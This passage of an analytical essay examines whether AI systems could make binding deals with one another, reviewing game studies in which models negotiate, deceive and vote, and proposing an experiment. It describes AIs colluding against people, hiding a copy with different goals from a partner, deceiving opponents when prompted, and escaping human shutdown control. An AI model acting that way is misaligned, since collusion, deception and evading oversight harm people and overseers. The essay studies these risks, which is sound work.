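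*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* argues against Hanson that if AIs can merge their goals, they do not need a law to keep the peace among themselves, and so do not need to preserve one that happens to protect people.

Binding promises would make side deals easier in the example with Three, Four and Five. Five could promise never to attack Three, and together they could remove Four. But Three could make the same kind of deal with Four against Five. If the winners share the benefits in proportion to their power, Three gets 43% by joining Four and 38% by joining Five, compared with 25% if all three survive, so Five might become the victim despite being the strongest. To prevent that, Five could offer Three an equal split, which would still raise Five's own share from 42% to 50%.

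The same technology could also help the defenders. If all three first bound themselves to protect whichever of them was attacked, no two could make a deal against the third. People might be unable to join such a pact, because an AI cannot inspect a government's future intentions the way it might inspect another AI's code. Their exclusion would draw a clear line between people and AIs, which would make an attack on people look like a special case.

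It is doubtful that AIs could do any of this. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* points out that AIs may have no explicit list of goals to merge. It compares reading another AI's code to looking at a person's brain scan, which would reveal little about the person's plans unless we understood brain scans much better. An AI might also show its partner one copy of itself and keep another with different goals elsewhere.

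Human control could also hinder such deals. *Strategic implications* argues that an AI that people can shut down or change would have trouble merging with one they can't. A buyer would gain little from a promise that the target's developer could cancel the next day. This gives people some protection, but the essay warns that AIs under human control may be less competitive as a result.

### How models bargain in longer games

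*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a game that more closely resembles buying neutrality. Four players fight over a map based on the board game *Risk*. Each has a secret goal of controlling two regions, and the first to reach its goal wins. Players can negotiate in private, promise not to attack and send each other troops, but promises aren't enforced.

Forty people played 82 games, each against three AIs. The researchers then had AIs play from the same 82 starting positions, once with a mix of six models and once with Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest of the six.

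| | Humans | Mix of models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

The models agreed to more deals than the humans did and promised their opponents far more help. The difference between humans and the mix of models in deals accepted without a counteroffer is less certain (p = 0.057, just short of the usual standard of significance). The abstract also overstates how unreliable the humans were. They kept significantly fewer agreements than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the difference between them and the mix of models could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43).

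The researchers also changed the models' instructions. Telling a model to deceive when necessary raised its win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%, and telling it to bargain harder raised the rate to 30.9%. The other models were evidently easy to exploit. But a model that accepts a deal quickly has not necessarily overlooked the possibility of a later attack. It may have judged the deal to be good, or it may just be agreeable because developers train assistants to be.

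*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) reports 999 games, based on the television show *Survivor*, played by 49 models. Each game starts with seven players. In each of five rounds, they talk in private and vote one player out, and the eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two. In one published game, ZJLW and XTFR agreed in the first round not to vote against each other. In the third round, another player warned that XTFR and PXBB seemed to be working together. ZJLW joined those two in voting out the player who gave the warning. Two rounds later, XTFR and PXBB voted ZJLW out.

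One game cannot show how often this happens, and Murphy did not measure it. He did find that eliminated players were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own developer. The effect was strongest for OpenAI's models, at 15.7 points, and was not statistically significant for Anthropic's. These voters no longer risked elimination. Players had anonymous names, so the voters may simply have preferred arguments written in a style like their own.

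Models sometimes become warier of a player that grows stronger. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had models play *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven powers negotiate and fight over Europe. The other players' opinion of a power usually fell as its army grew. They may have feared being attacked next, but a power with a growing army has usually been attacking someone, and its victims already have reason to dislike it. OpenAI's o3 stayed popular even with a large army, as a power trying to buy neutrality would want to. However, its opponents were six copies of a small model that may have been easy to win over.

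Developers have since released stronger models than any in these games. The newer models may look further ahead or bargain harder, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current models would do.

### An experiment that would isolate the fear

None of these experiments isolates the fear of being next, because none varies only whether the buyer can attack the target later. A simple game could do this. The buyer has a power of 5, the rival 4 and the target 3, and the stronger side wins every fight. The buyer offers the target points to stand aside. The target keeps this payment whether or not it survives, and gets another 100 points if it survives to the end. If the target refuses, it joins the rival and they defeat the buyer.

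Researchers could then compare three versions:

- The buyer cannot attack the target after defeating the rival. The target should accept any payment.
- The buyer can attack the target, and would gain by doing so. The target should refuse anything below 100 points.
- The rules are the same as in the second version, but the researchers also tell the target that the buyer will attack.

If targets ask for more in the second version than in the first, the fear of being next is affecting how much they ask for. If they ask for still more in the third, some of them had failed to foresee the attack. If they accept small offers even in the third version, they understand the danger but give it too little weight, or do not care about the points. About 400 games of each version would usually be enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points in how often targets accept a given offer. This is feasible,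 since O'Neill and colleagues ran more than 1,100 games.

In further versions, researchers could tell the target that a different model will replace it before the second attack, make the buyer a copy of the target, or let the buyer give up its ability to attack. People could play the target too, for comparison. Researchers would also need to vary the story and hide the purpose of the game, since a model trained on texts about Yu and Guo may recognise the problem and give the textbook answer.
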